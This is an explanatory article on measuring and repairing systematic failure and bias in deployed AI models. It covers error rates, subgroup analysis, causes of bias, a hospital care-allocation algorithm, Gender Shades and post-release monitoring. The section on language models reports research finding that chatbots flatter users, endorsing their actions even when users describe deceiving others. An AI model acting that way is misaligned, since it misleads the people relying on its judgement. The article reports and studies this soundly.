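# Handling known poor performance and bias in deployed AI models

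## Systematic failure and how it is measured

A machine-learning model is a program that learns from examples how to turn an input (an X-ray, a job application, a typed question) into an output (a diagnosis, a score, an answer). Every such model makes mistakes. Some are scattered without pattern, but others are concentrated in cases that have something in common, such as X-rays taken from the side, applicants over 60, or questions typed in Welsh. This concentration of mistakes is called a systematic failure, and anyone who knows about it can predict which cases the model is likely to get wrong. An organisation that has deployed a model (put it to work on real cases) and knows where it fails must decide whether to retrain it, correct its outputs, keep certain cases away from it, have a person check those cases, or withdraw the model.

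Repeating a measurement averages out random error but not systematic failure. In *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) describe random error as something that may distort a result on one occasion "but balances out on the average". Averaging ten readings from a bathroom scale corrects for random wobble, but not for a scale that always reads two kilos heavy. Similarly, a second scan will probably help a patient whose first scan the model misread by chance. But if the model regularly misreads that kind of scan, neither a second scan nor going to another hospital that bought the same model will help.

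### What counts as bias

People who argue about whether a model is biased often use the word in different senses. In everyday speech it covers any leaning, from a harmless tendency to outright prejudice. Emory and Grossman (2026), in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI ‘Bias’ for Legal Practice*, point out that autocorrect is useful only because it leans towards "the" and away from "teh". They also note that a gambler who slips a loaded die into a game cheats the other players, while pupils can build an identical die without wronging anyone if their teacher has promised the whole class a better grade for rolling sixes by any means they can think of.

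In statistics, a model is biased if its errors consistently lean in one direction, whether or not anyone is treated unfairly.

Schwartz and colleagues explain that US courts recognise both disparate treatment, where a decision treats someone worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex, and disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms one group. For hiring, federal guidelines long supplied a rule of thumb under which a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate counted as evidence of disparate impact. If a screening tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio is 0.7 and the tool falls short. Because the rule compares only selection rates, a tool can fall short even if it makes no statistical errors.

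That measure is now losing its official standing. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US employment discrimination law, has approved a final rule rescinding the guidelines, according to *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) from SHRM, the American human-resources association. In a June opinion, the Justice Department had called the EEOC's reading of disparate impact unconstitutional. In July, the Education Department stopped counting unintentional harm to a group of students as discrimination, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The statute has not changed, though. When the EEOC's rule was still a proposal, SHRM noted that neither it nor the June opinion binds the federal courts or removes the legal basis for disparate-impact claims.

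Data can be statistically sound and still lead to legally and morally biased decisions, because the data accurately record an unjust history. *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024) takes this point from work by the philosophers David Danks and Alex John London. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (Waters and Honenberger, 2025) distinguishes "error biases", a mismatch between model and reality, from "inequality biases", a difference in how a system treats groups. It adds that unequal treatment is sometimes right. For example, a financial questionnaire that treats everyone alike by asking even US citizens about their green cards is worse than one that asks only non-citizens.

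The most usable test of whether a failure is bias against people comes from Friedman, Brok and colleagues (1996). *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems* calls a technology biased only if it discriminates against some people both systematically and unfairly. A model that fails on blurred photographs fails systematically but wrongs nobody, so its failure is poor performance rather than bias. A glitch that unfairly rejects one applicant is not bias either, because it does not recur.

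Poor performance on one type of input can also be poor performance for a particular group of people. Hospitals use portable X-ray machines largely for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department, so a model that is weak on portable images is weak on some of the sickest patients. The distinction between types of input and groups of people also affects which repairs are acceptable. If a system refuses a blurred photograph, the user only has to take another, but refusing to serve women over 60 would be a further wrong.

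### Error rates, thresholds and calibration

Suppose a model screens 1,000 people for a disease that 100 of them have. The share who truly have it, 10%, is the *base rate*. The model flags some people and passes over the rest, which gives four possible outcomes. ("Positive" means only that the thing sought is present, which for the patient is usually bad news.)

| | Ill (100 people) | Healthy (900 people) |
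|---|---|---|
| Flagged (170) | 80 true positives | 90 false positives |
| Not flagged (830) | 20 false negatives | 810 true negatives |

The *false positive rate* is the share of healthy people whom the model wrongly flags, here 90 of 900, or 10%. The *false negative rate* is the share of ill people whom it misses, here 20 of 100, or 20%. *Precision* is the share of flags that are correct, here 80 of 170, or 47%. *Accuracy* is the share of all answers that are correct, here 89%. A model that flagged nobody would be 90% accurate but would miss every ill person, so accuracy alone is a poor guide when the condition being detected is rare.

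Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If both error rates stay the same but only 10 of the 1,000 people are ill, the model catches 8 of them and wrongly flags 99 healthy people, so precision drops to about 7%. When two groups have identical error rates but different base rates, a flag is therefore much more likely to be correct in the group with the higher base rate. This is one reason fairness measures conflict.

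Most models produce a score, and a person then sets a *threshold*, the score above which the system acts. In the first example, raising the threshold might cut false positives from 90 to 30 but increase missed cases from 20 to 40. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to miss a disease than to alarm a healthy person. The relative harm of the two errors is different for a cancer scan than for a fraud accusation.

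*Calibration* is how closely the model's scores match the actual frequency of the outcome. If the model gives 200 people a 70% chance of being ill, about 140 of them should turn out to be ill. Suppose exactly 140 do, made up of 80 of the 100 men and 60 of the 100 women. The model is then perfectly calibrated at that score for the whole population, but the score is ten points too low for men and ten points too high for women.

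### How an average covers a failing group

The same thing happens to error rates, and usually without any cancelling out. Take 10,000 cases, of which 9,000 come from group A and 1,000 from group B. The model gets 4% of group A wrong, which is 360 cases, and 20% of group B, which is 200. Each group counts in proportion to its size:

overall error = 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.6% + 2.0% = 5.6%

People in group B get a wrong answer one time in five, five times as often as people in group A, but the overall error rate of 5.6% doesn't reveal this. *Worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever group fares worst, makes the problem visible because it is only 80%, compared with 94.4% overall.

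An improvement in the average is just as uninformative. If the developer cuts group A's error from 4% to 3%, the overall error falls to 4.7% and group B gains nothing. If the developer halves group B's error instead, the overall error falls to 4.6%, which is almost the same result. A model can also fail on an entire small group with little effect on the overall error. If it gets all 50 unusual cases wrong, those mistakes add half a percentage point.

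A *group* here is a set of people or cases that somebody has named in advance, such as women over 60 or night-time images. A *slice* is any subset that shares some feature, whether or not anyone has named it. Slices can overlap. *Domino* (2022), an influential paper on finding slices automatically, requires each one to capture a concept that an expert in the field would recognise. Without some such requirement, a random handful of misclassified images could count as a slice. As *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) observes, such a handful has a high error rate but probably nothing else in common, so it doesn't help predict the next mistake.

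Methods differ in what they compare a slice with when deciding whether it counts as a failure. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) requires the slice's average loss (a numerical penalty for wrong answers) to exceed the whole population's by more than a chosen margin. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) compares cases that have a feature with cases that lack it, among those with the same true answer. The choice matters when the failing group is large, because the group then raises the population average it is compared with. For example, if groups A and B, with error rates of 4% and 20%, were the same size, overall error would be 12%. Group B would look 8 points worse than the population and 16 points worse than group A.

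The margin is a matter of judgement. To create a failure they could study, Liu and colleagues trained models to spot an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, with side views making up 2% of the positive examples. They kept a model for the experiment only if its accuracy differed by at least 10% between the two views. A hospital might reasonably worry about a much smaller gap.

These figures have to come from cases the model did not train on. A large neural network can fit its training examples almost perfectly, so its mistakes on those examples are a poor guide to how it will perform on new cases.

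Group comparisons can also miss unfairness to individuals. Schwartz and colleagues give the example of US disability law, under which an employer may be at fault if an assessment screens out a capable applicant because of a disability. Disabilities vary so much that disabled applicants as a group may score as well as everyone else while a particular applicant has no fair chance. Closing a gap between group averages does not remove the employer's duty to accommodate that person.

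### What changes after release

Before release, developers test a model on a fixed set of cases with known answers. After release, the cases are no longer fixed, and the correct answers are often unavailable. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the difficulties that practitioners meet, drawing on three workshops and 87 papers. It does not measure how common each problem is, but other research explains how several of them work.

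Data can change in two ways, which Emory and Grossman illustrate with a shop that predicts demand from past sales. If the shop's customers grow older but people of each age keep buying the same things, the inputs have shifted (data drift). If customers of the same age start buying different things, the relationship that the model learned has changed (concept drift). Data drift alone can raise the overall error rate. If group B grows from 10% to 30% of the 10,000 cases, overall error rises from 5.6% to 8.8%, even though the model and each group's error rate stay the same.

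True outcomes arrive late or never, sometimes because of the model's own output. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) notes that a hospital that acts on a warning may prevent the event that would have shown whether the warning was right. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) includes a small worked example in which the deployed model accepts only one type of case, and every accepted case turns out well. The decision-maker's records then contain no errors, regardless of how the rejected cases would have turned out.

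After a cardiac arrest, doctors who judge that a patient will not recover may withdraw life support, and nobody then finds out whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) warns that a model's accuracy on patients with known outcomes can mislead, because earlier judgements about who would recover determined which outcomes became known. The missing cases are therefore not a random sample, and collecting more of the same records will not supply the missing outcomes.

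People adapt to systems too. Once job applicants learn which phrases a screening tool rewards, they all use them, and the phrases no longer distinguish good candidates. A system can also reach users its designers didn't have in mind. Friedman and colleagues described American educational software built around competitive games, which put pupils from more cooperative cultures at a disadvantage. They called this emergent bias because it appears only once a system is in use.

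The organisation that discovers a failure often does not own the model. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops complained that they had little visibility into outside suppliers' applications and struggled to keep up with vendors' rapid releases. A hospital or police force that buys a model usually cannot retrain it. It can change which cases it sends to the model, what its staff do with the results and, if the vendor allows it, the threshold, or it can stop using the product. A vendor's update may also fix a known failure, or bring it back, without the customer doing anything.

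### From finding a failure to checking the repair

Handling poor performance in a deployed model naturally starts with finding the failure, followed by diagnosing its cause, choosing a repair, and checking that repair. Finding the failure is the step most often missing. A review cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration came with a plan for surveillance after release.

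Fixing a performance gap starts with finding its cause, because the same gap can have different causes. Group B's 20% error might come from too few training examples, careless labelling, or a bad camera at the clinic that most of group B attends. More data of the same kind would help with the shortage, do little about the labels, and waste money if the camera were at fault.

Checking a repair means measuring every group again on new cases, including the groups that had no problem before. Suppose a test set has 9,000 cases from group A and 1,000 from group B, and retraining cuts group B's error rate from 20% to 12% but raises group A's from 4% to 5%. Group B now has 80 fewer errors and group A has 90 more, so the overall error rate rises from 5.6% to 5.7% and the repair fails if judged by the average. Whether it was worth making depends on how much a mistake harms people in each group.

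## Kinds of bias and their causes

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) uses two invented cases to show why "biased data" is too vague a diagnosis to act on. In the first, a medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She suspects, correctly, that her training records include too few women who had heart attacks, and adding more improves the model. In the second, a colleague trains a model to rate job applicants from their CVs, using scores that human assessors gave to earlier candidates. The model seldom rates women as suitable. Adding many more women to the data changes nothing, because the model learned the assessors' prejudice and the scores on the added CVs reflect the same prejudice.

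Their framework identifies seven sources of harm, which arise at stages running from the world that produces the data, through collection, training and testing, to everyday use. The sources overlap, and one system can have several. The order matters for repair, because a change at one stage usually leaves faults from the other stages in place.

### An unequal world, accurately recorded

Suresh and Guttag use *historical bias* to mean the harm done by data that accurately record an unjust world. Their example is word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Software computes the numbers for each word from the words that appear near it in large bodies of text. Embeddings associate "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men, and those computed from one decade's writing reproduce that decade's prejudices. Translation programs and chatbots that use embeddings can repeat these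 stereotypes.

When data accurately reflects an unequal world, there is no measurement error to correct, so someone has to decide what the output should be. An earlier version of the framework, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019), notes that women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018. An image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would have been accurate, but Google chose to show more women. Developers can similarly over-sample some cases in training data, deliberately making the data less faithful to the world.

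### Too few examples

A model learns less about things that appear rarely in its training data. Researchers have long used ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, to train image classifiers. About 45% of the photographs come from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China. Classifiers trained on ImageNet are worse at recognising a bridegroom, for instance, when the photograph comes from Pakistan or India.

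Careful sampling doesn't always prevent this. If 5% of adults aged 18 to 40 are pregnant, a representative sample contains 19 other people for every pregnant one, and the model will probably perform worse for pregnant people. Developers may have to overrepresent small groups in the data.

More training examples help only if they are labelled correctly. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, notes that skin-disease models trained mainly on light skin perform worse on darker skin, and so do the dermatologists who label the training images. Adding more images of darker skin would therefore also add more wrong labels.

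### Faulty measurement

A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a finger. The device misses low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in White patients, according to the same guide. Any model that uses the readings as input inherits this error, and no one could detect it from the readings alone.

Random measurement error largely averages out, but error that differs between groups causes harm. If managers watch one factory more closely than another, they record more mistakes there, even if the workers are equally careful. Women go undiagnosed more often than men when a condition's symptoms include self-reported pain, so diagnosis records are a less accurate measure of who has the condition among women than among men.

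### The wrong target: an algorithm for allocating care

A *proxy label* is a measurable substitute for what one wants to predict, such as a diagnosis that stands in for a disease. The best-documented failure of a proxy label concerns a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", a programme that gives people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Unlike most outside researchers, they had access to the algorithm's inputs, scores and training target, as well as data on the patients' later health.

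The algorithm produced a risk score from a year of insurance claims, which covered age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and past costs but not race. The hospital automatically put forward anyone at or above the 97th percentile and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

At the same score, Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for White patients. They also had higher blood pressure, worse diabetes, and more severe kidney failure and anaemia. To estimate what this did to access, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a series of swaps. They replaced a White patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient below it, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically identified for the programme rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. (Both figures are shares of the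 people flagged, not a Black patient's chance of getting help.)

The gap arose because the developers used spending as the label. Insurance data don't record who needs care, so the developers predicted the next year's spending instead. The algorithm predicted spending well. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had less surgery and fewer specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers considered other barriers to care, such as transport, time off work, mistrust and discrimination. An accurate forecast of spending was therefore bound to understate how sick Black patients were, and checking calibration only against spending would not have revealed the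 problem.

The researchers then trained three models of their own that differed only in the label:

| Label | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

The patients whom the chronic-conditions model ranked highest accounted for 12.1% of all spending, modestly less than the 16.5% for the total-cost model. Even 26.7% is well short of the simulated 46.5%, probably in part because the simulation used illnesses already on record, whereas a model would have to predict them.

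Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Random selection within each band of scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have made it 26.9%.

The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million of its own insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients*. The researchers and the manufacturer then built a label that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of chronic conditions, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. The researchers reported that this reduced bias by 84% (Chicago Booth gives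 86%), which would leave an excess of about 7,800 conditions. That result came from an experiment with the company's data, not from hospitals using a changed product.

Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified the product as Impact Pro, from UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum. New York regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it. UnitedHealth publicly defended its cost model as "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", which nobody had disputed.

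Obermeyer later recalled, in the Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias*, that the company's staff had seemed genuinely motivated to fix the problem. The researchers then examined cost-predicting algorithms at several other insurers and found that all of them were biased. Obermeyer (2024) told the US Senate in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* that many of the biased algorithms the researchers had studied were still in use.

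### Why reweighting cannot correct a wrong label

Reweighting makes some training examples count for more than others, and it's a common remedy when a group is small. It cannot repair a label like spending. Suppose a developer trains a model *f* to predict each patient's cost *c* from features *x* by minimising the weighted squared error:

Σ wᵢ (cᵢ − f(xᵢ))²

For any set of features, the best prediction is the weighted average cost of the patients who have those features. Suppose a White patient's care costs $10,000 and an equally ill Black patient's costs $8,200. If their features differ, as their past treatment often will even with race left out, the model learns to predict $10,000 for the White patient and $8,200 for the Black patient. Counting every Black patient ten times doesn't change the second prediction, because the average of ten costs of $8,200 is still $8,200.

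If the two patients' features are identical, the model has to give both the same prediction, which is $9,100 with equal weights. Tenfold weighting lowers it to about $8,360 for both. This doesn't help the Black patient, and it makes the illness that the model was supposed to detect harder to see in both patients.

A developer could weight each patient individually, so that people who are ill but cheap to treat count for more. That would help, but the developer would need to know who is ill, and could then train the model on illness directly.

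Giving a model more information can make it worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) considers models that predict arrest as a stand-in for crime. If two people have identical arrest records but one lives in a heavily policed district, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. A model that uses the district will still give that person the higher score, because the heavier policing also makes another arrest more likely.

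Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version for models in which the extra feature has a linear effect. Such a model predicts the true outcome better without the extra feature if, among people who are alike on the other features, it rises with the proxy but falls with the true outcome, or the reverse. However, developers can check only how the feature relates to the proxy, and have to rely on assumptions about how it relates to the true outcome. When Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on 25,918 real felony cases, they had to simulate who reoffended.

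Where better labels exist, a small sample may be enough to compare them. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes AEquity, a method for choosing the least biased label, and tests it on the health-cost problem using 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. A new label can also capture information that the old one left out. In the Commonwealth Fund interview, Obermeyer described training a model on knee X-rays to predict the pain patients reported instead of the grade radiologists gave. The model accounted for patients' pain better than the grades did, especially for Black patients. Researchers had developed the grading scale by studying white male coal miners in England in the 1940s and 1950s.

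### One model for unlike groups

Sometimes the labels are sound and every group has plenty of examples, but the same input means different things in different groups. Suresh and Guttag call this *aggregation bias*. Levels of HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to diagnose and follow diabetes, appear to vary with ethnicity and sex in complicated ways, so a single model of diabetic complications may suit no group well. (HbA1c was also Obermeyer and colleagues' measure of diabetes severity, but their blood-pressure result does not depend on it.)

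If a woman has no recorded family history of breast cancer, she may be at low risk, or her relatives may have had poor access to doctors and never been diagnosed. Obermeyer points out that a screening model with no information about race cannot adjust how much weight it gives to the missing history. Hiding group membership from a model, a commonly proposed safeguard, therefore does not solve this problem and can prevent a fix.

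### Shortcuts and other effects of training

Training adjusts a model to lower its average error on the training data. When developers shrink a model to save memory, it tends to keep information about common features and lose information about rare ones. Differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one person's record can influence a model, also weakens the influence of small groups. Suresh and Guttag class both effects as *learning bias* because the performance gap between groups grows even though the data have not changed.

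A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes image classifiers that recognise cows on grass but miss them on a beach. Grass was a reliable clue in the training photographs and was easier to learn than the shape of a cow.

In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network to detect pneumonia using X-rays from two institutions. About 34% of the images from one showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other. Networks could identify which institution an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time, partly from details such as the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect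 ranking, sorting the images by institution alone scored 0.86 for detecting pneumonia. The trained network scored 0.93 on new images from the same two institutions and 0.82 on images from a third.

That drop is consistent with the network having partly learned to recognise the hospital, although differences in patients and equipment could explain some of it. More X-rays from the same two institutions would not have helped, because the marker would have predicted pneumonia in those too.

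### Tests that leave the failing group out

Developers can release a weak model without noticing if their test data have the same gaps as their training data. Women with darker skin made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two standard face-analysis test sets. A later audit showed that commercial products did badly on these women, but those errors would have lowered the products' scores on the two test sets only slightly. Companies compare their products on such tests and improve what the tests measure, so a poor test can affect many products, even though it doesn't itself make any single model worse.

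### Misuse, change and feedback

A model can pass a fair test and still do harm when people use it for a purpose it was not designed for. For example, courts have used scores designed to predict reoffending to help set the length of sentences, which means that a defendant's personal characteristics are used to justify more time in prison. Suresh and Guttag call this *deployment bias*. The term also covers cases in which developers test a model as if it acted alone, although in practice a judge or doctor interprets its output.

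*Distribution shift*, which covers both data drift and concept drift, can happen even when a model is used as intended. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely used sepsis alarm in April 2020. The pandemic had changed the mix of patients, and the alarm was going off when it shouldn't.

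In a *feedback loop*, the model's output shapes the data that later versions learn from. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but police happened to record 55 offences in one and 45 in the other last year. If they send all their extra patrols to the district with 55, they will find more crime there, and next year's gap will be wider. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To Predict and Serve?*, ran a published crime-prediction algorithm on drug offences recorded in Oakland, California. The algorithm would have directed police towards Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although survey estimates showed similar levels of drug use in both groups. When they added the extra offences that those patrols would find, the algorithm's predictions for the same places rose further. The study was a simulation and did not measure what any police force did.

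### Forms peculiar to language models

Developers train a chatbot to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, then adjust it, partly using people's ratings of its answers. Prejudice in the text and quirks in the ratings end up in the chatbot. The measurements below date from 2024 and 2025. Developers have since released newer models, so the gaps may have changed in size.

Models trained to avoid expressing stereotypes can still make stereotyped associations. *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapted a psychological method that uses word pairing to measure people's associations. It tested eight models trained to avoid prejudice and found stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, such as a link between men and science. Asking a chatbot directly whether women are worse at science is therefore a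 weak test for bias.

Prejudice against dialects is similarly hard to see. In *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions About People Based on Their Dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave several generations of models, up to GPT-4, statements in African American English or standard American English and asked for a verdict in a hypothetical trial. The models convicted speakers of African American English 68.7% of the time and speakers of standard American English 62.1% of the time. Training on human ratings had improved what the models openly said about Black people, but not how they treated the dialect. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) also found prejudice against speakers of German dialects. Explicitly labelling someone a dialect speaker led to more prejudice than the dialect alone did.

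Political slant is harder to measure, because people disagree about what a neutral answer would be. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, had about 10,000 Americans judge 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Anthropic's *Measuring Political Bias in Claude* (2025) instead compared how well models handled matched requests from opposite political sides. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The two results are compatible, since a model can help both sides equally with their essays and still lean one way when answering a direct question.

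Models perform worse in some languages mostly because there is less text to train them on. Far more text exists in English than in Swahili or Wolof, for example. *MMLU-ProX* (2025) tested 36 models on the same 11,829 exam questions in 29 languages and found performance gaps of up to 24.3% between languages with plenty of text and those with little.

Flattery, which researchers call *sycophancy*, arises in the same way as the bias in the health-care case. Developers want good answers but train models on answers that people rate highly, and people like agreement. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than human advisers did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. Participants rated the flattering answers as better. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o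 model in April 2025 because it was sycophantic. Training on more ratings of the same kind would make the flattery worse.

### Matching the repair to the cause

Suresh and Guttag did not include a checklist of remedies because they did not want to suggest that a complete set exists. The pairings below are starting points for a diagnosis, and a system whose bias has two causes will need a repair for each.

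| Cause | Test that reveals it | Repair that can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | Ask affected people whether accurate outputs are acceptable; error rates will look normal | Over- or under-sample on purpose, change the objective, or don't automate the decision |
| Too few examples | Measure error by group, and see whether it falls as examples increase | Collect more examples from the group, with sound labels |
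| Faulty measurement | Compare readings with a more reliable instrument, group by group | Replace the instrument or procedure, or drop the input |
| Wrong label | At equal scores, compare groups on the real goal (illness, not cost); try AEquity on a small sample | Choose a new label; reweighting and more data will not help |
| One model for unlike groups | See whether separate models beat the shared one | Let the model use group differences, or build separate models |
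| Compression or privacy training | Compare each group's error before and after the change | Alter the training objective, or accept a larger or less private model |
| Shortcut | Test on cases where the clue is missing or reversed, such as a new hospital's scans | Remove the clue, or add data in which it doesn't predict the answer |
| Unrepresentative test | Compare the make-up of the test data with that of real users | Rebuild the test and report results by group |
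| Misuse in deployment | Observe what staff do with the output | Restrict the use, redesign the display, or withdraw the system |
| Distribution shift | Compare current inputs and errors with those at release | Retrain on recent cases, reset the threshold, or pause |
| Feedback loop | Check outcomes in a random sample that the model did not choose | Gather data independently of the model's decisions |
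| Flattery | Ask the same question while stating opposite opinions | Change what the ratings reward |

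## Testing performance on named groups

If a model performs poorly for a group that someone has already identified, testers can usually detect this by splitting the test results by group instead of averaging them. Researchers call this *disaggregated evaluation*. The calculation takes minutes, but deciding what to compare and finding enough cases takes much longer.

### Setting up the comparison

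Some of the groups to test come from the law (sex, race, age, disability), and others depend on how the system works. Skin tone matters for a system that uses a camera, and accent matters for a speech recogniser, but neither has much to do with a model that reads bank statements. Testing combinations of two traits can reveal a failure that is averaged out when each trait is tested separately. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested a Microsoft product that guessed people's sex from a photograph. It misclassified 10.7% of women overall, but the error rate was 1.7% for women with lighter skin and 20.8% for women with darker skin.

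Every test case needs a group label. People can state their own group, an observer can judge it from a photograph, or the tester can use a proxy recorded for another purpose, such as country of birth.

The error to compare across groups is the one that hurts people, which is probably a false negative for a cancer scan and a false positive for a fraud accusation. Comparing overall accuracy is risky because a group with more false alarms and fewer missed cases can have the same accuracy as other groups.

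### How many cases a comparison needs

An error rate measured on a sample is only an estimate. For an observed rate *p* in *n* cases, the usual approximate 95% interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model gets 5% of 100 test cases wrong, the margin of error is plus or minus 4.3 percentage points, so its true error rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 9%. Halving that margin takes four times as many cases.

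Comparing two groups is even harder. Suppose the model makes 5 errors in 100 cases from group A and 10 in 100 from group B. Group B's error rate is twice as high, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +12 percentage points, so the true rates could be equal. A tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size needs roughly 430 cases from each group.

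Some error rates are calculated from only part of a group. If 1,000 women take a test for a disease that 10% of them have, the false negative rate for women is based only on the 100 who have the disease. Combining traits makes the groups smaller still. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations, so even 4,000 cases give an average of only 100 in each. Testers often have to collect extra cases from small groups.

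The formula fails when the model makes no errors, because it gives an interval of zero width. Dividing three by the number of cases gives a better upper limit on the true error rate. For example, a model that makes no errors on 100 cases could still have a true error rate of up to about 3%.

### Many comparisons, and gaps too small to matter

A test at the usual 5% significance level raises a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no real gap between groups. If a tester runs 20 independent comparisons on a model that performs equally well for every group, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

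The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so each of the 20 has to meet a threshold of 0.25%. This guards well against false alarms but misses many real gaps. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported gaps. The tester sorts the p-values (the probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance) from smallest to largest and compares the *k*th of *m* with a limit of 5% × k/m. The tester then reports every result up to the last one that falls under its limit. Suppose the smallest p-values in 20 comparisons are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.03, and the rest exceed 0.05. The tester would report four gaps without correction, three with Benjamini–Hochberg and one with Bonferroni.

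The right correction depends on how the results will be used. A team looking for problems to investigate can tolerate false alarms, since it can collect more cases from the flagged groups, but an auditor about to publicly accuse a company can't.

A gap can also be real but too small to matter. With a million cases in each group, a difference between error rates of 5.0% and 5.1% is unlikely to be due to chance. Testers therefore need a second cut-off for the size of the gap, and should set it before they see the results.

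Comparing pass rates can give a different impression from comparing rejection rates. If a hiring tool passes 98% of one group and 95% of another, the ratio of the pass rates is 0.97, well above the four-fifths mark. But the tool rejects 2% of the first group and 5% of the second, so the second group's rejection rate is two and a half times the first's.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

Standard test sets lacked the photographs Buolamwini and Gebru needed, so they collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for their high share of women in parliament and their range of skin tones. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types, which the researchers combined into "lighter" and "darker". In spring 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft and IBM, and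 through Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii.

The researchers sent their results to the companies in December 2017, without naming the products, and published the names in February 2018. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018. The last two columns show the gap in percentage points between each product's best and worst groups.

| Product | Darker women, 2017 | Darker men, 2017 | Lighter women, 2017 | Lighter men, 2017 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
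|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 33.8 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 34.4 | 16.7 |

All three companies had released new versions, and IBM, the fastest, did so within 66 days. Overall error also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 points, so the companies had not narrowed the gap by doing worse on lighter-skinned men. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, did much worse on darker-skinned women in 2018, with error rates of 31.4% and 22.5%.

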